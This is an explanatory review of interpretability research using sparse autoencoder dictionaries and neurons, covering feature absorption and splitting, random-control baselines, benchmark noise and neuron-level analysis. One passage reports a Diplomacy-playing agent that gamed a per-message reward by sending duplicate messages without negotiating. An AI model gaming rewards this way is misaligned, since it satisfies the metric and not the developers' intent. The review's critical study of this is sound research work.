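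One group of four latents, for Napoleon, empires and royal titles, suggested that the agent increasingly played the part of an emperor. The latents for empires and titles rose sharply around step 13, and counts of related words followed the same trend. Other groups suggested that the agent more often corrected itself mid-thought, switched to foreign languages or divided the map into "your area" and "my area".

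For comparison, the researchers had language models summarise each game and then each training step, and finally propose hypotheses about the whole run. With this method, they found broader changes, such as more aggression towards Germany and fewer errors when using the game's tools.

### Which hypotheses helped

To test a hypothesis, Yan and colleagues showed LLM judges two excerpts of 250 tokens, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came later. The judges answered once without the hypothesis and once with it. A hypothesis passed if it significantly improved their accuracy. Three developers of the Diplomacy environment also rated a set of hypotheses without knowing where each came from:

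| Source of hypotheses | Passed the test | Rated helpful | Rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of latents | 26 of 29 (90%) | 85% | 83% |
| Single latents | 9 of 20 (45%) | 63% | 72% |
| Language model summaries | 3 of 14 (21%) | 90% | 86% |

The developers liked the summaries best, although these did worst in the test, probably in part because the excerpts were short. A 250-token excerpt has room for a royal title but may not reveal a plan to betray an ally that unfolds over several turns.

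The test is also biased. If a hypothesis said that a behaviour increased, the researchers chose a late excerpt that showed the behaviour and took the other excerpt at random. A judge could then answer correctly by picking the excerpt with the behaviour, even if the behaviour was equally common throughout training. The pass rates may therefore reflect how easy the behaviours are to recognise more than whether they changed.

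When Yan and colleagues chose both excerpts at random, the average improvement was similar, at about 7 to 8 percentage points. This is reassuring, but they report pass rates only for the biased version.

### When people used the hypotheses

The researchers then gave the same kind of task to 32 volunteers, with 18 hypotheses and a few pairs of excerpts for each. Without a hypothesis, people were right about 48% of the time, no better than guessing. Eight hypotheses improved on this and ten made it worse:

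| Hypothesis | Source | Accuracy | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| More claims to separate spheres of influence | Latents | 100% | +52 |
| More focus on opposing Germany | Summary | 89% | +41 |
| More playing the part of an emperor | Latents | 83% | +35 |
| More formal non-aggression pacts | Latents | 33% | −15 |
| More diplomacy in foreign languages | Latents | 20% | −28 |
| Less trouble with the tool for submitting orders | Summary | 0% | −48 |

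Seven of the 12 hypotheses from latents helped people, compared with one of the six from summaries. The hypothesis about foreign languages did not help people, although it had raised the LLM judges' accuracy by 34 points, so success with LLM judges does not guarantee that people will benefit. Yan and colleagues explain that several of the pairs shown to people contained no foreign language.

The individual figures are uncertain because there were only 277 responses. The changes also all seem to use the same 48% baseline, although the paper describes a comparison on matching pairs. If they do, a hypothesis could look harmful just because its pairs were difficult. The study is still a useful warning about relying on ratings, because experts can find a hypothesis clear and interesting even when it doesn't help someone trying to use it.

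### Duplicate messages and diary entries

The most interesting discovery was an unintended incentive to send duplicate messages. To encourage negotiation, the developers had given the agent a small reward of 0.02 for each message it sent during the phases when players move. One latent showed that the agent had learned to earn more of this reward by repeating messages, without any real negotiation.

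While looking into this, the researchers found that the agent had also started writing duplicate entries in its diary, a tool for keeping notes during the game, even though it got no reward for them. The latents for the two behaviours rose together during training, and a text search confirmed both patterns.

Yan and colleagues think the habit spread from the rewarded action to a similar unrewarded one. That is plausible, and worrying if it is common, since developers who check only the rewarded actions would miss the side effects. But the evidence is a correlation within one training run, so the agent might have become more repetitive for some other reason. Retraining it without the message reward would show whether both kinds of duplicate disappear.

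The latents also differed between the two runs before the rewards did. The rewards were similar until step 9, but from step 6 a classifier based on 20 latents could identify which run a trajectory came from, with an AUC of at least 0.8. Nearly all of the classifier's performance came from one latent, for correctly using the tool that ends a phase of the game. Only the successful run learned to use it. With only two runs, we can't tell how often such a signal would predict failure. Once developers know about the problem, they can monitor it more simply by counting uses of the tool.

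### Putting the hypotheses into a prompt

Finally, Yan and colleagues tested whether the behaviours they had found could help a model that had not trained on the game. They added descriptions of ten behaviours, with three examples of each, to the instructions of a Qwen3 model playing as France. Its average score was 43.65, about 14.2% higher than the 38.20 it averaged with the normal instructions.

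The paper reports that this difference is significant, with t = 2.91 and p = 0.006, but these figures don't match its description of the experiment. The t statistic is the difference between the averages divided by its standard error. The reported standard deviations are 8.06 and 2.24, so with n games in each condition,

t = 5.45 / √((8.06² + 2.24²) / n)

For n = 20, this gives 2.91. But the paper describes 20 games in total, ten in each condition, and n = 10 gives only 2.06. That would put p slightly above 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. Either the researchers played 40 games or the evidence is weaker than they report.

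Even if the improvement is real, it is hard to attribute to the latents. The paper attributes all ten behaviours to groups of latents, but two of the behaviours, opposing Germany and taking calculated risks, closely match hypotheses from the language model summaries. The prompt also contained 30 examples of play and negotiation, which might have helped regardless of the descriptions. A fairer comparison would give the other agent a prompt of the same length, with examples chosen at random from the same successful run.

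## How dictionaries split, absorb and mix concepts

The methods described so far use a latent's activity to measure how often a concept occurs. This measure can be wrong even when the latent has a good label, because training rewards a dictionary for using few latents, whether or not any of them covers a whole concept.

### Splitting

A small dictionary may have one latent for all punctuation marks. A larger one may have separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, and none for punctuation in general. Researchers call this feature splitting. Bussmann and colleagues point out that the general concept is still in the reconstruction, because the direction of each specific latent includes a share of the punctuation direction. But no single latent represents it, so someone reading the labels could miss that the model treats punctuation as one category.

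Splitting can be an improvement, as when a latent for the word "bank" splits into one for rivers and one for finance, which separates two unrelated meanings. In other cases, whether splitting helps depends on the question. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary with one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". This split is useful for studying capitalisation but gets in the way of counting all the words that start with the letter. Splitting does the most harm when the question is about the general concept and the analyst looks at latents one at a time.

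### Why absorption lowers the loss

In feature absorption, the general latent remains but doesn't activate on some inputs it should cover. Bussmann and colleagues fitted dictionaries of several sizes to a small language model trained on children's stories. In the dictionary with 300 latents, one latent was active on "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In the dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent. "Female words" would still look like a good label for the general latent, even though it misses "Lily".

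A small example shows why training favours this. Suppose that restaurant reviews contain complaints, represented by the direction (1, 0), and mentions of cold food, represented by (0, 1). Cold food comes up only in complaints, and both concepts always have a strength of 1. A complaint about something else is then the vector (1, 0), and a complaint about cold food is (1, 1). Two dictionaries can reconstruct both vectors exactly:

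| | Separate concepts | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the complaint latent | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction of the cold-food latent | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Activations on another complaint | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations on a cold-food complaint | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| L1 cost of a cold-food complaint | 2 | 1.41 |

The second dictionary adds the complaint direction to the cold-food latent. The new direction is (1, 1) divided by its length, √2, so an activation of √2 reproduces the review without the complaint latent. The sparsity penalty falls from 2 to √2, or about 1.41. An ordinary encoder can produce these activations. If the complaint latent's encoder row is (1, −1), its dot product is 1 with other complaints and 0 with complaints about cold food.

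Training can reach this solution gradually. If a fraction α of the complaint direction moves into the cold-food latent, the cost of a cold-food complaint is

cost = (1 − α) + √(α² + 1)

This keeps falling as α rises, from 2 when α is 0 to about 1.62 when α is 0.5 and about 1.41 when α is 1. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a move lowers the L1 penalty whatever the strengths of the two concepts. Switching to TopK doesn't remove the incentive, because absorption needs one active latent instead of two, which frees a place for something else.

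The example depends on cold food occurring only in complaints. If some reviews praised a cold soup without complaining, the second dictionary would have to subtract the complaint direction to reconstruct them, which is impossible because activations can't be negative. The reconstruction would also be inexact if the relative strengths of the two concepts varied from review to review, so absorption in real data is likely to be less tidy.

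Chanin and colleagues confirmed the role of the hierarchy with artificial data. They trained a dictionary of four latents on sums of four perpendicular directions. When the directions occurred independently, each got its own latent. When one direction occurred only together with another, more general one, the general direction's latent did not activate if both were present, and the specific direction's latent became a mixture of the two directions.

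### The first-letter experiment

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model using first letters, a property they could check for any word. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to name the first letters of words and trained a linear classifier for each letter on the model's activations. They then searched public dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the latent that best matched each classifier.

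No dictionary's latents did as well as the classifiers. One latent seemed to detect words starting with "s", with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" activated instead. Its direction was about a fifth as well aligned with the classifier for "s", but its activation was about five times as strong, so it added a similar amount of information about the letter.

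The researchers then tested whether the model used that information. Setting the "short" latent to zero affected the model's answer far more than zeroing any other latent. After they removed the "s" component from the latent's direction, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the model relied on the "s" component that the latent had absorbed.

To measure how common this is, they calculated

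absorption rate = words showing absorption / words the classifier gets right

A word counts as a case of absorption if the classifier identifies its first letter but none of the main latents for that letter activate. Another latent must also point partly in the classifier's direction and affect the answer clearly more than any other latent does. This test probably undercounts absorption, since it misses words where several latents together take the place of the main ones, or where the main ones are weakened but still active. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later token.

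The researchers found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in dictionaries with more latents and in those with fewer active at once. Later measurements on layer 12 of the same model used BatchTopK dictionaries with 65,536 latents. Bussmann and colleagues found a rate of 0.49 with an average of 40 latents active. Jin and colleagues found 0.19 with 100 active, although they also used different training text.

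These rates may not apply to a concept such as sarcasm. First letters offer many opportunities for absorption, because every common word has one and may also have its own latent. Sarcasm may offer fewer, because a sarcastic remark rarely consists of one fixed word. However, nobody can tell in advance which specific cases of a concept will get their own latents.

### Hedging and composition

A dictionary with too few latents can instead mix concepts that occur together, because a mixed direction can give a lower reconstruction error. Suppose it has one latent for both emojis and exclamation marks, and half of the responses with emojis also have exclamation marks. Let (1, 0) stand for a response with emojis alone and (1, 1) for one with both. If the latent's direction is (1, 0), the squared error is 0 for emojis alone and 1 for both, or 0.5 on average. If the direction is (0.8, 0.6), which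 mixes the two, the errors are 0.36 and 0.04, or 0.2 on average.

The mixed direction reconstructs the responses better, so training tends towards it. The latent may then also be active on a response with exclamation marks and no emojis. This merging of correlated concepts in a narrow dictionary is called hedging. The reconstruction error causes it, so relaxing the sparsity penalty wouldn't prevent it, but adding latents could. Hedging is a particular concern for the very small dictionaries used on preference data.

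*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) describes an example of mixing. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents for Google's Gemini text embeddings, one latent was active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and a question about Autobots, the robots from the Transformers films. A dictionary of 131,072 latents had separate latents for the word "transform", the film franchise and electrical transformers.

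Composition can occur even when concepts are independent. A dictionary may have a latent for red triangles instead of one for red and another for triangles, because a red triangle then needs one active latent instead of two. An analyst counting how often red occurs would have to find the latents for red triangles, red squares and red circles, and add up their counts.

### Whether there is a right size

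Small dictionaries merge concepts and large ones split them. Patrick Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders don't find a final, correct set of units at any size. Part of their evidence is the result mentioned earlier, that only a third of the latents in a dictionary of twice the size represent new concepts. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but the other two-thirds of the larger dictionary's latents represent concepts similar to those in the smaller one, only more sparsely.

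The rest of their evidence comes from training a second dictionary on the directions of the first dictionary's latents. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) explain in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that many latents were approximately sums of a few more basic components. In related work cited by Chanin and colleagues, a latent for Einstein broke down into components for "German", "physicist" and words starting with "E", so a latent with a clear label can still be a compound.

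Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They prove that if embeddings are sparse sums of fixed "atomic" features, larger dictionaries should, under certain conditions, recover more of these features, starting with the most common. They tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents for two embedding models. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a close match in every larger dictionary.

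Some general latents also disappeared and came back. The table shows how often the best latent for the prefix "a" was active on three kinds of input in the Gemini dictionaries:

| Latents in the dictionary | Inputs starting with "ab" | With "ap" | With "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many active latents as the largest ones (128 instead of 32). This suggests that too tight a limit on active latents caused much of the splitting. It may also help explain why others, who compared sizes at similar sparsity, found more absorption in larger dictionaries. Anyone training a larger dictionary should therefore also try allowing more active latents.

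This doesn't prove that the largest dictionary contains the true units. The researchers counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, so matched directions could still differ in meaning. They also studied only embeddings of whole texts, so the result may not hold for a language model's activations at each token.

Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries on the same data with different random seeds, which set the network's starting values. For a dictionary of about 131,000 latents trained on activations from Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents recurred across seeds. The figure for embeddings was 70%, but it came from a different model and a very different dictionary size. Peng and colleagues found that common latents were more likely to persist, and a dictionary of 131,000 has many more rare ones.

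A latent that doesn't recur across dictionaries may still describe a real pattern that another dictionary divides differently. A concept's absence from a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that it is absent from the data, and the number of latents about a subject is a poor measure of the subject's importance.

### What this does to a summary

The numbers in this part are invented. Suppose chatbot A uses emojis in 30% of its answers and chatbot B in 20%. With a single emoji latent, the difference is 10 percentage points. A larger dictionary has five emoji latents, for faces, hearts, hands, animals and flags. If each answer uses only one type and the types are equally common, each latent is active on 6% of A's answers and 4% of B's, a difference of 2 points. An analyst who reads only the top five differences would see these lists:

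| Rank | With one emoji latent | With five emoji latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emojis, 10 points | Apologies, 7 points |
| 2 | Apologies, 7 points | Numbered lists, 6 points |
| 3 | Numbered lists, 6 points | Questions, 5 points |
| 4 | Questions, 5 points | Caveats, 4 points |
| 5 | Caveats, 4 points | Greetings, 3 points |

The largest difference between the chatbots is missing from the list. An LLM judge wouldn't catch this, because it checks only the hypotheses it receives.

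Absorption can even reverse a difference. Suppose 40% of the reviews in corpus A contain a complaint, compared with 20% in corpus B. Three-quarters of the complaints in A are about cold food, which B never mentions, and a cold-food latent has absorbed them:

| | Corpus A | Corpus B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with a complaint | 40% | 20% | +20 points |
| Complaint latent active | 10% | 20% | −10 points |
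| Cold-food latent active | 30% | 0% | +30 points |
| Either latent active | 40% | 20% | +20 points |

Anyone who looked only at the complaint latent would conclude that complaints are twice as common in B. A judge would correct this error by reading the reviews and finding more complaints in A.

Pooling over tokens can reduce the error. With binary or maximum pooling, a review counts if the complaint latent is active on just one of its tokens. If half of the cold-food reviews also complain about a rude waiter, the latent will be active on 25% of A's reviews, and A will correctly rank higher, but by 5 points instead of 20. A dictionary trained on embeddings of whole texts gives each latent only one activation per review, so pooling can't fill a gap in the general latent.

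### Changing how the dictionary is trained

Matryoshka training has the best-documented effect on absorption. The smallest nested dictionary must reconstruct the input on its own, so if it has no room for a "Lily" latent, its latent for female words has to cover Lily. Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for a Matryoshka dictionary, compared with 0.49 for the BatchTopK dictionary in the same test. The Matryoshka dictionary also needed an average of one latent per first letter, versus three for BatchTopK.

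Explained variance fell slightly, from 72% to 70%, and training with five nested dictionaries took about 50% longer. Hedging may be another drawback, because the innermost dictionary is narrow by design.

Jin and colleagues' method, C2R, adds a penalty to the loss instead. For each latent, it finds the latent with the most similar direction and multiplies the square of their similarity by a measure of how active the two are over a batch. In the cold-food example, the separate directions are at right angles, so the penalty is zero. The absorbing directions have a similarity of 0.71, so C2R penalizes them.

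The researchers compared C2R with three other designs on Gemma 2 2B, training each with five random seeds. One, OrtSAE, penalises similar directions regardless of how active the latents are. Overlap is the average similarity between each latent's direction and its nearest neighbour. The prediction score measures how well the model's predictions are preserved when it runs on the reconstructions, and the label score is the accuracy of an LLM judge. Both scores have a maximum of 1.

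| Design | Absorption rate | Overlap | Prediction score | Label score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.333 | 0.962 | 0.931 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.187 | 0.960 | 0.931 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.104 | 0.962 | 0.930 |
| C2R | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.963 | 0.931 |

In this test, the Matryoshka design's absorption rate is about half of C2R's, although Jin and colleagues describe C2R as the best on absorption. C2R had the least overlap and slightly better predictions, and the researchers report that it absorbed least on two larger models. However, its penalty can discourage latents for distinct concepts that have similar directions. The Matryoshka design looks like the better choice for counting how often a general concept occurs, since the loss in predictions is tiny.

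The label scores are almost identical, although absorption differs by a factor of five, so a good label score does not show that a latent covers its whole concept. A more direct check is to collect examples of the concept, including its most common specific forms, and see which ones do not activate the latent.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. It assigns specific latents to a general parent and allows them to be active only when the parent is. For example, a "Lily" latent assigned to the latent for female words could not be active when its parent was inactive. This works only if the parent is right, so the method reassigns unused latents during training.

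On GPT-2 small, Tree SAE was about as good as the Matryoshka design at avoiding absorption and splitting, and it reconstructed activations better. It also found more pairs of latents in which the general latent's direction contributed to the specific concept. The main drawback is that its rigid structure leaves more latents dead than other designs do.

Thomas Fel and colleagues developed archetypal dictionaries for vision models to reduce instability. Each latent's direction must be a weighted average of real data vectors, which leaves less room for directions to vary between seeds. But stability doesn't guarantee separate concepts. In the cold-food example, the absorbing direction points at a real review, (1, 1), while no weighted average of the reviews points along (0, 1). A strict version of the rule would therefore allow the absorbing dictionary and exclude the one with separate concepts.

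### Working with an existing dictionary

An analyst who can't train a new dictionary can group latents and count the documents that activate at least one latent in a group. In the invented examples, this would restore the 10-point difference in emojis and the 20-point difference in complaints. This is easy to compute, but the analyst has to find the latents that belong in each group, preferably before cutting the list to those with the largest differences.

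Labels and similar directions can both suggest which latents belong in a group. Being active together is a less reliable guide. Cao and colleagues found a latent for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", that was also weakly active wherever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" was active. Grouping these latents by co-activity alone would wrongly classify American political parties as a kind of time.

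When a latent mixes concepts, requiring other latents to be active at the same time can help. A text that activates both the mixed "transform" latent and a latent for films is probably about the franchise. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that such combinations can pick out concepts that no single latent can. Combinations still cannot pick out some concepts, particularly when the task is to separate a specific case from the rest of a general one.

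### Rerunning with other seeds and sizes

The dictionaries used with embeddings are small and take little compute to train, so training several is practical. It is useful to vary the size as well as the seed, since a small dictionary may have the general latent that a large one has split. The headline study combined two sizes for a similar reason. Training several dictionaries for a 70-billion-parameter reader model would take far more compute.

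To find a stable core of latents, Martin-Linares and Ling trained a Matryoshka dictionary of about 65,000 latents seven times. After each round they selected the latents that contributed most to the language model's predictions, and 197 latents were selected after both of the last two rounds. Each round kept the encoder directions selected in the previous one, so the rounds weren't independent and some of the agreement came from the procedure itself. The count of 197 is therefore weak evidence of how many latents would recur if training started from scratch.

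Keeping only the latents that recur across dictionaries makes sense for a set that people will reuse for years, but in a search for hypotheses it could discard true ones. If one dictionary suggests that raters dislike sarcasm and four others have no latent for it, it is better to have a judge mark sarcasm in new pairs and test whether it predicts the raters' choices. Extra runs are then mainly useful for finding candidates that a single dictionary would miss.

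## Testing a dictionary against random and simpler alternatives

Retraining a dictionary shows whether its latents are stable, but a stable dictionary could still be no better than a partly random one or a method that needs no dictionary. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 made these comparisons.

### Good reconstruction without the true features

Nobody knows the true features of a real model's activations, so Korznikov and colleagues first made artificial data. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each vector by adding about 20 of them. They then trained dictionaries of four designs, each with the correct number of latents (3,200) and active latents (20). To measure recovery, they compared each true direction with the most similar latent direction.

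In the easier setting, where all the features were equally common, the BatchTopK dictionary explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries failed in the same way, while TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

In the more realistic setting, the most common features were active on about one vector in 16 and the rarest on one in 300,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

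These frequencies help explain why reconstruction can look good when recovery is poor. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so a dictionary can miss the other 92% and still reconstruct much of each vector. The most common 43% account for about 99%, but TopK's explained variance was no higher than that of the other designs. Explained variance therefore did not show which dictionary had found more of the features.

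The test is harsh in that it has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, or one for every five, whereas the researchers' dictionaries for a real model had one active latent for every 14 dimensions. But TopK's near-perfect result in the easier setting shows that the other designs' failure there wasn't due to missing information. TopK also did best on a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features. Its advantage didn't carry over to real activations, where partly random versions of it again came close to the trained one.

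### Three controls with random parts

For the real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. They compared fully trained dictionaries with three controls:

- In the frozen decoder, the latents' directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns when each latent should be active.
- In the frozen encoder, random rows determine what each latent responds to. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
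- In the nearly frozen decoder, each direction starts at random and can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.

The researchers report that the controls match trained dictionaries, with label accuracy of 0.87 compared with 0.90, probing accuracy of 0.69 compared with 0.72, and causal editing scores of 0.73 compared with 0.72. However, no single control achieved all of these scores. These are the results for BatchTopK dictionaries with 160 active latents:

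| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Nearly frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The nearly frozen decoder is the best control for reconstruction and editing, but the frozen decoder is better at probing. Across two designs and three model layers, with three seeds each, the trained dictionaries were significantly better than the controls in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing. The controls therefore don't fully match the trained dictionaries, but the gaps are much smaller than one would expect if the scores measured how much a dictionary had learned.

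"Nearly frozen" is also a little misleading. A direction d with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point r can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6c

where c is any direction at right angles to r. Training can choose c freely, so the latent can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a concept's direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a nearly frozen latent has almost no chance of lining up exactly with a given concept, which is true, but it can still learn a good deal about one. When they raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the 0.6 to about 0.31, explained variance fell to 0.691 and the editing score to 0.681. Probing accuracy barely changed.

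### Labels and edits from random latents

To score labels, the researchers sampled 200 latents from each dictionary and had GPT-4o mini test each label on 100 new texts. Half of the texts activated the latent, so guessing would score 0.5. The nearly frozen decoder averaged 0.88, close to the trained dictionary's 0.90. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

The frozen encoder is the most relevant control for describing a dataset, because a summary depends on which texts activate a latent, and the encoder determines that. The other two controls train the encoder, so their good labels don't show that random latents are readable. Still, 30% of 73,728 is more than 20,000 latents. An analyst could find many readable examples in a dictionary whose encoder directions are random, so a few impressive latents are no evidence that training worked.

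The causal editing test uses facts such as "Paris is in France". It replaces some of the latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", using a trained mask to choose which ones. After a good edit, the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves the others unchanged.

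An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first part and 1 on the second, or 0.5 overall. On layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B, every dictionary, including the trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. Those results can't show that random dictionaries edit as well as trained ones, because neither kind seems to have edited much. The results on layer 12 are more informative, and the nearly frozen decoder did as well as the trained dictionary there.

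Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not of the method itself. That seems right, because their controls show that a good score isn't enough to validate a dictionary, but also that training improves most scores.

### Noise in the benchmarks

Some of the gaps may be small because the measures are noisy. Chanin examined six measures from SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for dictionaries. The standard test of probing with one latent uses five datasets, and two single scores must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. Korznikov and colleagues used this test and found a gap of 0.029 between their trained dictionary and the frozen decoder. They averaged over three seeds, which makes the comparison more precise, but the gap still wasn't significant. A version of the test with 113 datasets, based on the probing study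 by Kantamneni and others, can detect a difference of 0.004.

Two of the six measures have worse problems, and Chanin recommends using neither. Spurious correlation removal starts with a biased classifier, such as one trained on data in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when certain latents are set to zero. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether removing the latents for one class harms the classifier for that class more than the others. When Chanin removed 500 latents, both scores fell as the dictionaries trained, as if training made them worse. On artificial data, spurious correlation removal also ranked worse dictionaries higher when many latents were removed.

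Even the better measures often fail to distinguish similar dictionaries. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka dictionary that differed only in the number of nested levels, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different version scored best for each seed. An analyst choosing between two similar dictionaries should therefore test them on the intended task rather than rely on a small benchmark lead.

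### Readable latents from an untrained model

Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders in the usual way on transformer language models with random weights. The autoencoders still find features, a result that Korznikov and colleagues list among the method's documented limitations. These models have learned nothing from text, so a readable latent in their activations can't represent something they learned.

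One possible explanation is that the structure is already in the text. Each document contains only a few of the many possible words and topics, and a random network may preserve much of this pattern in its activations. A dictionary could then have a latent for Croatian text even though the network has learned nothing about Croatian.

This matters a great deal to someone explaining the network but much less to someone describing the documents. A latent that is active on Croatian texts is useful for describing them, whatever the reader model has learned. Someone describing documents needs to know whether a trained reader model gives better latents for harder concepts, such as sarcasm, which depend on more than the words present.

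### Concepts from the signs of raw activations

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) look for concepts in a trained model without training a dictionary in *The Signs Were Always There*. They pass each token through the model on its own and record only whether each entry of the activation vector is positive or negative. A concept is a set of entries whose signs tend to be the same across the concept's tokens. If the pattern for a concept is (+, −, +, +) and a new token has (+, −, +, −) on those entries, three of the four signs match and the token scores 0.75.

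The tests covered 175 concepts, such as animals, emotions and professions, on four language models. With 50 example tokens per concept, the patterns separated the concept's tokens from the rest of the vocabulary with an AUC of at least 0.995. The concept tokens in this test seem to be the same ones that defined the patterns, which makes the task easier. On running text, the average AUC was between 0.82 and 0.96.

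A control worth copying is to search for the single dictionary entry that best separates a random set of tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. In a test of 100 random sets of 50 tokens each, the best entry scored no higher than about 0.63 to 0.65 for 95% of the sets, depending on the model. Guessing would give 0.5, but picking the best of thousands of entries raises the score expected by chance. Real concepts averaged 0.85 to 0.88.

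Reversing a concept's signs while the model ran made the concept's tokens less likely, and reversing random entries had no such effect. This supports the claim that the model relies on the pattern as a whole, because the effect appeared only after the researchers reversed more than about 200 to 500 entries. The entries that detect a concept mostly differed from those that produce it, as with the latents that Arad and others studied.

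Without any labels, the method found between about 37,000 and 682,000 groups of tokens per model, many more than the number of latents in most dictionaries. But a group of tokens is simpler than most of the concepts in this report. No list of words defines sarcasm or a refusal, for example. The method is therefore a serious alternative to dictionaries for finding subjects and vocabulary, but it has not yet been shown to work for properties of whole texts.

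### The case for reading neurons directly

Each neuron in a language model computes a number and adds a fixed direction, scaled by that number, to the activation vector. A neuron therefore works much like a latent, except that it is part of the model itself. Researchers turned to dictionaries because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, but in 2026 several groups questioned that assumption.

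In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons can represent the computation behind a model's behaviour as sparsely as sparse autoencoder latents can. They also built a method for tracing these computations using only neurons.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued more broadly that neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things can have a coherent explanation. He had helped establish the older view. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. Another neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". These meanings look unrelated without knowing how the neuron developed during training.

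In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. About 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these shares depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. *I Can See Everything*, a blog post about the reactions, points out that GPT-2 XL is an older model, so the rise to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison, reporting that Cammarata now judges about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL to have one main meaning. This comparison is still inexact because the tools and the standard have changed.

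*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a 2026 Goodfire paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, examines neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on a small share of strong activations. Given a neuron's description, a judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it. The comparison passages were random text, though, and even a vague description can do well against those. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

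*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, measures what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both a password-cracking program and a book of the Bible. In both cases it promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. Its automatic description, written from the texts that activate it, doesn't mention John.

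In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron could add one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when it was moved to most other layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons mostly represented related concepts.

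Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Hindustan Times reports that he also worries that people may be able to understand part of what a neuron does but find it hard to guarantee a complete picture, since it could play a different role in combination with others. This objection applies equally to latents.

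In practical use, the results for neurons resemble those for dictionaries on known concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

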